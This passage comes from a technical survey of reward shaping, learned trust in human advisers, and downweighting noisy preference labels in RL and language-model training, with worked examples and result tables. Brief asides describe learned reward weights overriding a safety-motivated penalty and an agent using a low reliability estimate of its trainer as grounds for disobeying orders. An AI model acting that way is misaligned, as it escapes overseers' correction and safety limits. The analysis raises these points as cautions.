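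As in BiPaRS, the derivative stays negative below z = 0. The trained policy chooses A 70 per cent of the time when it ignores the bonus and 84 per cent of the time when z = −1. Reversing the person's reward thus improves even the finished policy, because the reversed bonus counteracts the penalty on θ. BARFI could achieve the same improvement by raising φ₂ and leaving the person's reward at zero, but the objective does not favour that solution.

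### Avoiding the large matrix

H is a matrix of second derivatives, like the one that makes BiPaRS's accumulated meta-gradient so expensive. BARFI avoids inverting it directly by using the *Neumann series*, which replaces division by repeated multiplication. For a number h between 0 and 1,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …

With h = 0.33, about the size of H in the two-action case, the exact answer is 3.0 and the first six terms add up to 2.7. The same series works for matrices, after scaling to keep their values in the right range. Each new term requires only the product of H and a vector, which standard software can calculate without writing out H. The computation for each term grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

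The series is less accurate where h is small. At h = 0.01, the true inverse is 100, but the first six terms add up to only 5.9. BARFI therefore underestimates how far the policy would move in directions where training constrains it only weakly. Gupta and colleagues typically stopped at the fifth power and found this worked in the grid world.

An alternative to the implicit version is to record every policy update and work backwards through them all. Gupta and colleagues built this alternative, BARFI unrolled, and found that its memory use and computation grew with the number of updates, because it has to keep every intermediate step. The implicit version needs only the final policy. It can also train that policy on stored experience, whereas BiPaRS collects a fresh batch under each new reward.

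In practice, though, BARFI changes the reward before the policy has converged. In its main experiments, it made 15 policy updates between reward changes, starting each time from the previous policy. The error in the gradient stays small if the policy stays close to the point where training would converge. A sudden change in the reward could leave the policy far from that point.

### Good and bad advice on CartPole and MountainCar

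Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with simply adding the person's reward and with potential-based shaping. On CartPole, where the best score was 500 this time, they took advice from a hand-tuned controller that balances the pole well. The well-aligned reward gave the agent 5 points for copying the controller and subtracted 1 otherwise. The misaligned reward reversed those signs.

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. The true reward is 1 at the top and zero everywhere else. One shaping reward encouraged the agent to push in the direction it was already moving, which is a known way to solve the task. The other encouraged speed, which is only partly right because the agent can keep collecting that reward by racing back and forth in the valley forever.

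| Method | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, reward for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain addition | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On CartPole, BARFI scored about 12 points less than plain addition when the advice was good and about 466 points more when it was bad. If these were the only two possibilities, plain addition would score higher on average only if the chance of bad advice were below about 2.5 per cent.

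The reward for speed is the more realistic test, since few people give advice that is wrong about everything. BARFI's advantage is smaller on it but still substantial. Gupta and colleagues list one set of settings for each task, which makes their CartPole result more convincing than the BiPaRS test with harmful guidance, for which Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate of the weights. But finding those settings took a lot of computation, and the experiments used 15 to 16 years of processor time in total.

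### How potential-based shaping turned the advice around

The potential-based results on CartPole look backwards, with failure on good advice and a perfect score on bad advice. The advice concerned actions, which the guarantee doesn't cover, so Gupta and colleagues used the natural extension:

F = γ · r_aux(s', a') − r_aux(s, a)

They point out that this can penalise an agent for following good advice. With γ = 0.99, two correct actions in a row, each worth 5 points, give 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05.

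Adding up the rewards that follow an action reveals a larger effect. The terms in between cancel as usual, leaving −r_aux(s, a) plus a discounted term from the end of the episode. This remainder depends on the action, unlike the −Φ(s) left by an ordinary potential. The agent loses 5 points for copying the good controller and gains 1 for doing the opposite, so the formula has reversed the advice. It also reverses bad advice, which explains the score of 500. That column of the table alone could make potential-based shaping look like the most robust of the three methods.

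The zeros on MountainCar need a further explanation, because the reward for speed depends only on the state. Gupta and colleagues prove that shaping with a true potential leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Wiewiora's corresponding result for Q-learning is more useful to the designer, because there the potential can improve the table of starting values, which policy-gradient methods don't have. An agent that almost never reaches the top of the hill has almost nothing to learn from, and the shaping doesn't change its average update.

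### The rewards that BARFI learned

In the grid world with the 50-point bonus for entering the centre, an ordinary policy-gradient agent learned to loop around the centre and never solved the task, while BARFI reached the goal. Gupta and colleagues' map of φ₃ shows that BARFI turned the misleading bonus into a penalty for entering the centre, although they describe the method as disregarding the bonus.

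Nothing in the true reward made BARFI stop at zero. On a five-by-five grid, 34 of the 70 shortest routes to the goal avoid the centre, so an agent can get a perfect score without going there, even if the person wanted it to read a gauge at the centre.

In another grid test, the guidance was wrong only near the start, where the reward grew with distance from the goal and so encouraged the agent to stay where it was. Near the goal, the reward correctly encouraged progress. BARFI learned weights that cancelled the misleading reward. This test resembles the half-wrong cart-pole test for BiPaRS, but the map gives clearer evidence that the correction was in the right place.

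The largest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The true reward was forward movement, and the shaping reward was a *control cost*, a small penalty for the force the runner applies at its joints. With the usual penalty, the runner learned to run under every method. When Gupta and colleagues multiplied the penalty by four, only the two versions of BARFI made progress on average over 15 runs. BARFI had much less to learn here than in the grid world, because φ₂ was fixed at 1 and φ₁ and φ₃ were each a single number for the whole task.

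The HalfCheetah result shows how much depends on the choice of true reward. The standard version of the task includes the control cost in the score. Gupta and colleagues reclassified it as guidance, so the upper level could weaken it whenever that made the runner go further. If an engineer had quadrupled the control cost because the motors were overheating, the same training would have overridden a safety limit, and the score would still have improved. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates the designer's preferences from the agent's reward for a related reason: the designer may observe things that the agent can't.

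### Reward learning for language models in 2026

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A *reward model* learns from preference labels to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is also a problem with two levels, because each change to the reward model changes what the language model writes, and so the answers available for comparison. The usual procedure doesn't account for that link, since it trains the reward model on text from an earlier version of the language model and then freezes it.

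*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* accounts for the link without computing H. It trains two policies side by side, one on the current reward and the other on the same reward plus a small term, weighted by w, that favours the upper-level goal. The method then raises the reward for whatever the second policy does more often than the first and lowers it for whatever the second does less often, in proportion to the difference divided by w. If the upper-level goal also depends directly on the reward, the method adds that effect.

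This works in the two-action case. At z = 1, a push of 0.1 towards the true reward raises the chance of choosing A from 30.1 to 31.5 per cent. The average bonus the policy receives from the wrong bonus of 2 on B therefore falls by 0.028, and dividing that change by 0.1 gives a derivative of −0.28. The implicit gradient gave −0.27, and the gap between the two shrinks as w gets smaller.

The paper proves that the method converges, which earlier work had done only for problems with a permanent bonus for random behaviour. That bonus makes the lower level easier to solve but changes the answer, so the new method gradually removes it. The guaranteed convergence is slow, since halving the bound on the squared gradient takes about 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 8 times if the bonus stays. The proof also guarantees only that the method reaches a reward that small changes no longer improve,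 which may not be the best one.

For the language test, the researchers trained a small model to write cheerful tweets. The language model and the reward model each had four layers. A rule-based program that scores the mood of a text supplied the preference labels. The new method produced more positive text than both standard RLHF and a method that alternates between the two models without calculating how one affects the other. This supports the claim that this effect matters, at least at a small scale. But the labels always agreed with the program's score, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle mistaken labels from people.

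Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works with a larger model and comes closer to BARFI's idea of adding a learned term to an existing reward. The method, MeRLa, trains the language model on

base reward + 0.3 · Φ(prompt, answer)

where the base reward comes from an ordinary reward model and Φ from a small extra network. Before the main training, MeRLa fits Φ on 64 auxiliary tasks. Three goals guide the fitting: the total reward should rank preferred answers above rejected ones, the rewards should be well spread out, and Φ should stay close to a potential-based form.

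Chu tested MeRLa on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, by comparing GRPO with and without it. GRPO is a common training algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and scores them against each other. Adding MeRLa raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers, from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent. It also raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 44.5 to 53.4 per cent.

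Chu calls the method bi-level, with RLHF as the inner loop, but the published algorithm has no inner loop while it learns Φ. It fits Φ to pairs of answers, which in effect makes Φ a second reward model, and trains the language model only after freezing Φ. Unlike BARFI, MeRLa does not change its reward according to how the resulting policy performs.

The paper's claim that Φ leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't hold either, because its proof wrongly treats the sum of the shaping terms as independent of the policy. That sum depends only on the first and last states, but the last state is the finished answer, which the policy writes. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by giving every final state a potential of zero. If MeRLa did the same and left out discounting, Φ would contribute equally to the reward of every answer to a prompt, so it would have no effect under GRPO, which only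 compares those answers with each other. The measured gains must therefore come from differences in Φ between answers, and those differences can change which answer scores highest.

That may be an improvement if Φ captures something the base reward model missed, but the only evidence for it during fitting is more preference labels. In BARFI, the true reward comes from a source separate from the person's guidance, so it can reveal mistakes in that guidance. Both of these language-model methods use human preferences as the upper-level standard, so if the labels are consistently wrong, a wrong reward will appear correct.

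## Estimating how reliable an adviser is

An agent that learns from both a reward and a person can compare the two and, over time, estimate how often the person is right. The methods in this section estimate this *reliability* directly. They model the *adviser*, the person or system that supplies feedback or suggestions, and use that model to calculate how much to trust each signal. BiPaRS and BARFI instead adjust a weight according to its effect on the true return.

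### Feedback as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called Advise, in *Policy Shaping* (2013). While the agent learns a game, a trainer watches and sometimes labels an action "right" or "wrong". Advise treats these labels as evidence about whether the action is the best one available, rather than turning them into rewards.

Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely to be good as bad before any labels arrived, then

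probability that the action is good = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose an action has two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones, so Δ = 2. If the trainer is right 80 per cent of the time (C = 0.8), the probability that the action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If C = 0.5, the trainer is guessing and the probability stays at 0.5. If C = 0.2, it falls to 0.06, because praise from someone who is usually wrong is evidence against the action. C therefore acts as a shaping weight. The agent uses the feedback when C is above 0.5, ignores it at 0.5 and reverses it below 0.5.

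The agent multiplies the trainer's probabilities by its own and rescales the results to add up to 1. Its own probabilities come from a version of Q-learning that tracks how uncertain each Q-value is. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer has a single best action in mind, so praise for one action also counts against the others. Suppose the agent estimates from experience that action A has a 30 per cent chance of being best and action B 70 per cent, and the trainer has twice labelled A "right". The chance that A is best then rises to 87 per cent if C is 0.8, stays at 30 per cent if C is 0.5, and falls to about 3 per cent if C is 0.2.

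Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is learning without feedback and 1 is the best possible result. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while turning the labels into rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well as learning without feedback, while the reward method did much worse than that in Pac-Man. But the researchers gave Advise the true value of C and left the other methods at settings tuned for perfect feedback. When half the actions were labelled and 80 per cent of the labels were correct, two of the other methods scored higher than Advise in Pac-Man.

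*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers who judged recorded games of Pac-Man, and set C at 0.7 for all of them. On one board, the agent averaged 354 points without feedback, 372 with the simulated trainer's labels and 413 with the volunteers'. The simulated trainer marked every departure from a single winning strategy as wrong, whereas the volunteers accepted several good strategies.

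Cederborg and colleagues also point out a weakness in the formula, which treats every label as independent evidence. Someone who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, the formula gives odds of about a million to one in favour of an action that has received ten "right" labels. If all ten repeat a single judgement, the odds should be only four to one.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

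Advise requires a value for C before training starts, but its users seldom know that value. Estimating it looks circular, because the agent needs the right answers to measure how often a trainer is right, but it needs an estimate of the trainer's reliability to infer those answers from labels.

*Expectation maximisation* avoids this problem by alternating between the two estimates. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) traces its use for this purpose to 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated observers' error rates and the true answers together. Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) added it to Advise in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*. Their trainers were household sensors, which gave feedback to a wearable device that was learning when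 better activity recognition was worth the extra power.

The calculation starts at C = 0.5. It first combines the labels with the agent's own experience to find P, the probability that the labelled action is best. It then updates C to the share of labels that were probably correct:

new C = [P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels] / total number of labels

These two steps repeat until C stops changing. Suppose the agent's experience gives an action a 90 per cent chance of being best, but a trainer has labelled it "right" twice and "wrong" eight times. The first update gives C = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. With C below 0.5, the eight "wrong" labels count in the action's favour, so P rises above 0.999 and C settles at 0.20.

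A trainer who is wrong 80 per cent of the time is as informative as one who is right 80 per cent of the time, because there are only two labels and the agent can swap them. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, confirmed this in Pac-Man, where simulated trainers who were right 20 per cent and 80 per cent of the time helped about equally. They also combined eight trainers who were right between 20 and 90 per cent of the time. The agent's estimates of their reliability all converged on the true values, and it learned faster than it did without feedback or when it assumed that every trainer was right 80 per cent of the time.

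Swapping labels works less well when advice has more than two possible values. If an adviser names one of four moves and always names a bad one, the agent can rule out that move but must still choose among the other three. An agent that doesn't model reliability gains nothing from consistent errors. In *Human-Machine Collaboration on Generative Meta-Learning*, Parakkal Unni and Kaski (2026) had a simulated expert reward an agent for adjusting a physics simulator towards realistic settings. The agent took the rewards at face value, and it performed poorly both when the expert was right 10 per cent of the time and when the expert was guessing.

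The estimate also depends on the agent's own experience, which may be misleading early in training. Suppose an action is the best one, but the agent gives it only a 40 per cent chance of being so. A good trainer labels it "right" eight times and "wrong" twice. The agent's estimate of how often the trainer is right, C, moves to 0.44, then 0.28, and finally 0.20, so the agent concludes that a good trainer is usually wrong. If it had started at 60 per cent, the same labels would have given C = 0.80. Yamagata and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging C over many situations, giving more weight to those where the agent has more information.

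Erskine and colleagues go further by inferring the best actions and every trainer's reliability together, so agreement between trainers also affects the estimates. Their agent requests labels only for the actions it is least sure about. They tested it on insulin dosing in a diabetes simulator, with four simulated trainers who were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. During training, a virtual adult's blood glucose was in the healthy range 60.6 per cent of the time without feedback, 80.4 per cent with labels on randomly chosen actions and 88.6 per cent with labels on the uncertain ones. In a Pac-Man test, an agent given the trainer's true reliability did better than one that estimated it. Erskine and colleagues haven't yet tried the method with real people.

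Another approach is for advisers to state how unsure they are. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) split each opinion about an action into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. To get the action's probability, the agent multiplies the uncertainty by a base rate, which is 0.25 when there are four possible actions, and adds the belief. An adviser who knows nothing about an action leaves its probability at 0.25, whereas one who could only say "fifty-fifty" would double it to 0.5. This method accounts for the doubt that advisers report, but it doesn't correct for an adviser who is confident and wrong.

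### Why a careful trainer can look unreliable

Advise assumes that a label depends only on the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption by asking people on a crowdwork site to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. After each step, the trainer set a slider between −50 (harsh punishment) and 50 (generous praise).

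The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, others saw an adequate dog that took a detour, and others saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Trainers who had seen the bad dog, for whom this was an improvement, praised its first step, with an average response of 9.8. Those who had seen the adequate or good dog criticised the same step, with average responses of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

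This is sensible teaching, but it would lead Advise to underestimate the trainer's reliability. Suppose a trainer labels the detour "right" five times while the dog is improving, then "wrong" five times once it can do better. The labels cancel out, so Δ is zero and the estimate of C for that action is exactly 0.5, regardless of the agent's own experience. This makes a careful trainer look the same as one who is guessing.

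MacGlashan and colleagues propose instead that feedback measures an action's *advantage*, its value minus the average value of what the agent currently does. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. The action worth 4 has an advantage of +1 for an agent that always takes the worst action, and −1 for an agent that always takes the best. Their algorithm, COACH, treats each piece of feedback as an advantage and uses it to update the policy directly. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

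The dog experiment is better evidence against the old assumption than for this new one. Trainers who had already seen the adequate dog punished it for doing the same thing again, even though that behavior should have an advantage of about zero. COACH also doesn't estimate how reliable a trainer is, so it corrects the misreading of a good trainer's feedback but doesn't protect the agent from a bad trainer.

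### Suggestions as clues

An adviser can also suggest what to do next, and may know things the agent doesn't. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) gives the example of a pilot flying low who knows there is another aircraft to the left. If air traffic control recommends turning left anyway, the pilot should consider what could justify the turn, such as high ground ahead.

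Their agent reasons in a similar way. It keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each situation it might be in. When the adviser suggests an action, the agent raises the probability of the situations in which a sensible adviser would have suggested it. The agent then chooses its own action, which may differ from the suggested one.

This requires a model of how advisers choose. The usual one is the *noisily rational* model, which Asmar and Kochenderfer trace to work in psychology by Shepard in 1957. It assumes that people pick better options more often, with errors likelier when the stakes are small:

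probability of suggesting action a in state s ∝ e^(λ · Q(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the action's value and λ, which can't be negative, is the adviser's reliability. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 0 picks each a third of the time. At λ = 1, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and at λ = 5 the adviser picks the best action 99 per cent of the time. If the actions were worth 5, 4.9 and 4.8 instead, an adviser with λ = 1 would choose almost at random, but its mistakes would lose little value. Advise, by contrast, uses the same C for trivial and serious errors.

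The 2022 method needs someone to set λ in advance. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) let the agent infer it by treating reliability as another hidden part of the situation. The agent allows for five types of adviser, with λ equal to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, and keeps a probability for every combination of situation and type. After each suggestion it updates them all:

new belief(s, λ) ∝ P(what the agent observes | s) × P(suggestion | s, λ) × predicted belief(s, λ)

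The predicted belief is the previous one, adjusted for how the situation and the adviser may have changed since.

A simplified chase shows how the two questions interact. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that its target is to the north and 20 per cent sure that it is to the west. Its adviser is equally likely to be a good one, who names the right direction 95 per cent of the time, or a useless one, who picks one of four directions at random. If the adviser says "west", the probability that the target is to the west rises from 20 to 53 per cent, and the probability that the adviser is good falls from 50 to 45 per cent.

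If the agent had been 99 per cent sure of north, the same suggestion would have raised the probability of west to only 4 per cent and cut the probability that the adviser is good to 9 per cent. The surer the agent is, the more it treats disagreement as a sign of a bad adviser. This is correct if its confidence is justified, but a mistaken agent would dismiss a good adviser in the same way.

### How well learned trust works

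Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on two standard problems. In Tag, the agent chases an opponent that it can't see until they share a square, and every move costs a point. In RockSample, a rover decides which rocks to collect without knowing which are valuable. The table gives the agent's average scores on Tag and a four-rock RockSample map with a poor adviser (λ = 1) and a good one (λ = 5), each making a suggestion at every step.

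| Agent | Tag, poor adviser | Tag, good adviser | RockSample, poor adviser | RockSample, good adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Always follows advice | −13.7 | −3.3 | 3.2 | 16.3 |
| Learns how much to trust | −8.0 | −2.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Knows the true reliability | −8.0 | −2.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |

Following the poor adviser was worse than having no advice, but an agent that learned how far to trust the same adviser did better than it would have alone. It also did almost as well as an agent that was given the adviser's reliability. The test was favourable, though, because the advisers followed the noisily rational model and their true reliability was always one of the five values the agent was considering.

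Another test in Tag used an adviser that didn't follow the model. It was a simulated sensor that pointed towards a wall when the opponent was near it and otherwise gave no suggestion. The agents had to request its advice. Those that learned how much to trust it scored about −7.4, while those without advice scored −10.8. But an agent that simply assumed λ = 5 scored −7.5, so most of the gain came from using suggestions as clues rather than from learning how reliable they were.

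An adviser's reliability can also change, as when a human operator gets tired. Asmar and Kochenderfer allow for this by assuming a 5 per cent chance at each step that the adviser has switched to another type. When an adviser in Tag became less reliable, the agent with this assumption recovered quickly, while the agent that assumed fixed reliability took much longer. The drawback is that, without new suggestions, the agent loses almost all of its estimate of an adviser in about 33 steps, roughly the length of one chase.

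### Paying for advice

In a second set of experiments, the agent received suggestions only when it used an "ask" action. In Tag, asking takes a turn, during which the opponent can move away. With an adviser who chose at random, an agent that assumed λ = 5 asked about 22 times per chase and scored −15.0. The agent that learned how much to trust the adviser, assuming fixed reliability, soon stopped asking. It asked an average of 0.33 times per chase and scored −11.3, close to the −10.8 for no advice. With a very good adviser (λ = 10), the same agent asked three times per chase and scored −7.1.

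In RockSample, where each question carried a one-point penalty, the agents that learned trust never asked, even when the adviser was very good. An agent that assumed λ = 5 asked that adviser between two and three questions per run and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe the decision not to ask as rational, since under the agents' initial belief the expected benefit of a question didn't justify the penalty. But an agent that never asks gets no evidence that could change that belief, so it keeps underestimating a good adviser.

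### What a low estimate means

All these estimates use the agent's own judgment of which actions are good. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent calculates the value of every action in advance from a complete model of the task. The adviser can tell it where the opponent is, but can't tell it that catching the opponent is the wrong goal. The agent with Advise has to learn which actions are good from the reward, but then uses what it has learned to judge the trainer in the same way.

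The methods therefore assume that adviser and agent share a goal. In their 2022 paper, Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that their method can handle poor suggestions but not malicious ones, which would push the agent's belief towards situations in which those suggestions would make sense. An honest adviser who wants something the reward leaves out could have the same effect.

With Advise, such an adviser can look incompetent. Suppose the trainer on the five-by-five grid wants the agent to make a detour to read the gauge. From experience, the agent gives the detour a 10 per cent chance of being the best move. The trainer labels it "right" eight times and "wrong" twice. Expectation maximisation gives C = 0.20, the same as for the trainer who really was wrong 80 per cent of the time, and each further "right" label makes the agent less likely to take the detour. In the noisily rational model,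 λ can't go below zero, so the agent may come to ignore the adviser but never does the opposite of what the adviser suggests. An agent that receives orders could still use a low estimate of λ as grounds for disobeying them.

Yamagata and colleagues suggest showing the estimates to the people who run the system. If a trainer's reliability looks low, a manager can check whether the trainer is making mistakes or whether the reward function and the rest of the set-up need correcting. In the gauge example, the labels are the same in both cases, so the manager would have to ask the trainer what the detour was for.

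## Downweighting doubtful preference labels in language model training

Language model developers collect very large numbers of preference labels. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH), a widely used set of dialogues, has more than 150,000 pairs of answers for training. Some labels are mistakes by tired or careless people, and rechecking them all would cost too much. There is also usually no true reward to check them against, because the labels are the main record of what people want. Researchers have still found ways to give doubtful labels less influence, mostly by comparing each label with other labels or with the model's own ranking of the answers.

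### What a flipped label does

A reward model gives each answer a score. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, so that a choice between answers A and B depends on u, the score of A minus the score of B:

probability that a person prefers A = σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

For each pair labelled in A's favour, training reduces the loss −log σ(u), which raises A's score relative to B's. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023, applies the same loss to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. It calculates u from the language model's own probabilities:

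u = β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π(A) is the probability the model now assigns to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability it assigned before preference training, and β is a scaling constant. If β = 1 and training has doubled A's probability and halved B's, then u = 1.39 and σ(u) = 0.80, so the model in effect assigns an 80 per cent probability to A being better.

A flipped label marks the worse answer as better. If A is better, a correct label now has a loss of 0.22 and pushes u up with a strength of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. A flipped label has a loss of 1.61 and pushes u down with a strength of 0.80. The flipped label's push is therefore four times as strong, and the imbalance grows as the model improves.

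Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what DPO learns from noisy labels. If 90 per cent of people prefer A, but 20 per cent of all labels are flipped at random, the share of labels favouring A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Fully trained DPO then learns a preference of 74 per cent instead of 90. It still ranks A first, but by a much smaller margin.

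### Two weights for each pair

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren et al., 2018) proposed a general remedy for wrong labels. The method chooses a weight for each training example so that the trained model does well on a small set of examples with trusted labels. This is bi-level optimisation with the trusted set in place of the true reward. Meta-Weight-Net, a 2019 method, used a small network to calculate each example's weight from its loss.

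Qu and colleagues bring the idea to DPO. Each pair has two possible weights, g⁺ for a label in favour of A and g⁻ for a label in favour of B. If q is the share of labels in A's favour, fully trained DPO now reaches

u = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g⁺ / g⁻)

Only the ratio of the weights matters. To turn 74 per cent back into 90, a label for A must count about 3.2 times as much as a label for B.

Their main theorem is that bi-level optimisation finds the correct ratio for every pair. The lower level trains on the weighted noisy labels, and the upper level scores the result on clean labels. For the proof, they assume unlimited data, training that reaches its optimum, and a model flexible enough to set its score for each pair independently. They also assume that any pair could enter the clean set, whatever its true label.

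A real language model shares its parameters across all pairs and is usually trained on only one label per pair. The theorem therefore shows that the method has the right target, but does not guarantee that training will reach it. Qu and colleagues present the theorem as an idealised result.

### Replacing clean labels with consistency

The theorem relies on clean labels at the upper level, but the practical method, PACMR-DPO, has none. It instead assumes that rewording a prompt shouldn't change which answer is better. A translation program turns the prompt into Chinese and back into English, and the answers are left unchanged. If the language model gives one answer at least a 60 per cent probability of being better for the original prompt, that preference becomes a temporary label. The upper level then measures how well the model predicts that label from the reworded prompt.

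A small network gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the sum of the two answers' scores and their difference u, defined here as the score of the answer the label favours minus the score of the other. When u is positive, the model's ranking agrees with the label, and the label generally receives more weight.

The network learns through a one-step meta-gradient, as in BiPaRS. The method makes a trial update to the language model and finds the direction of further change that would increase the upper-level loss. It then moves the model slightly in that direction and slightly in the opposite one, and compares each training pair's loss at the two points, which requires no second derivatives. If a pair's loss is higher at the first point, training on that pair lowers the upper-level loss, so its weight goes up.

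The method's weakness is that a consistent judgement can be wrong. Qu and colleagues examined the signal using a model trained on the original labels, with no flips added. In the confident cases from HH, its rankings for the original and reworded prompts agreed 97 per cent of the time but matched the data set's labels only 76 per cent. On a set of summaries, the figures were 94 and 83 per cent. A model trained on flipped labels would probably be wrong more often, and the upper level would then reinforce its mistakes.

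### A batch with 20 per cent of its labels flipped

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. They flipped the labels in 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training pairs by swapping the two answers. With 20 per cent of the TL;DR labels flipped, correct labels ended up with an average weight of 0.715 and flipped labels with 0.331.

For example, a batch might contain 100 pairs in which A is always the better answer, with 80 correct labels and 20 flipped ones. If the model is equally sure about every pair and the labels are unweighted, training stops when the model is 80 per cent sure of A. At that point, the correct labels push its confidence in A up with a total strength of 80 × 0.20 = 16, and the flipped labels push it down with a total strength of 20 × 0.80 = 16.

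With the average weights, the upward push at the same point is 80 × 0.715 × 0.20 = 11.4 and the downward push is 20 × 0.331 × 0.80 = 5.3. The model keeps moving towards A and settles at about 90 per cent. The weights roughly halve the influence of the flipped labels, which now carry 10 per cent of the total weight.

The table shows the same calculation for the other tests. It also gives each method's win rate, the percentage of 800 prompts on which GPT-5.1 chose the method's answer over one from plain DPO. Dr.DPO weights each pair by a fixed rule, and rDPO corrects the loss using the true flip rate, which the researchers supplied.

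| Task and share of labels flipped | Flipped labels' share of total weight | Win rate, PACMR-DPO | Win rate, Dr.DPO | Win rate, rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 10% | 61.6 | 55.4 | 45.4 |
| Summaries, 30% | 20% | 61.1 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Summaries, 40% | 33% | 61.1 | 49.6 | 52.4 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 15% | 65.1 | 60.5 | 44.5 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 24% | 74.0 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 39% | 40.6 | 39.9 | 41.4 |

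PACMR-DPO did best in five of the six tests, though its lead on summaries at 30 per cent is too small to mean much. The weights help least where errors are most common. With 40 per cent of the dialogue labels flipped, they barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones, averaging 0.52 and 0.50 respectively. All the results come from a single random seed.

Some of the benefit remains even when the weights aren't learned. Qu and colleagues tried setting each weight to σ(u), so that a label counts in proportion to how strongly the model already agrees with it. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, this fixed rule won 61.5 per cent of comparisons on summaries, slightly more than the learned weights, and 63.9 per cent on dialogue, ten points less than the learned weights.

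Qu and colleagues also tested a version with a clean set of 256 pairs for summaries and 512 for dialogue. Its win rates ranged from 9 points below PACMR-DPO's to 1.5 points above. They suggest a set this small may not represent the full range of preferences, even if every label is right.

### Estimating how often each label is wrong

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, make more use of a few clean labels. Their method trains a reward model on labels for single answers, like a thumbs up or thumbs down in a chat window. For each answer, a small network estimates two noise ratios: μ, the chance that a good answer was marked bad, and ν, the chance that a bad answer was marked good. With a good label written as r = 1 and a bad one as r = 0, the estimate of the true label is

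(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3 for some answer. A thumbs up becomes 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and a thumbs down becomes −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. These values look odd individually but are correct on average. A good answer gets a thumbs up 90 per cent of the time, so its average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A bad answer gets one 30 per cent of the time, so its average is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

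To learn the ratios, CleanRM compares the corrected labels with the clean ones using *optimal transport*, which finds the way to match two sets of points that gives the smallest total distance. The distance between a noisy example and a clean one is larger if their texts or labels differ. The network adjusts μ and ν to reduce the total distance, so that similar answers end up with similar labels.

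The reward model then trains on a loss corrected in the same way. In the example, a thumbs up counts as 1.17 times the loss for a good answer minus 0.17 times the loss for a bad one. Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if the noise ratios are right and μ + ν is below 1. The second condition means labels must be better than chance, so CleanRM, unlike Advise, can't use a labeller who is usually wrong.

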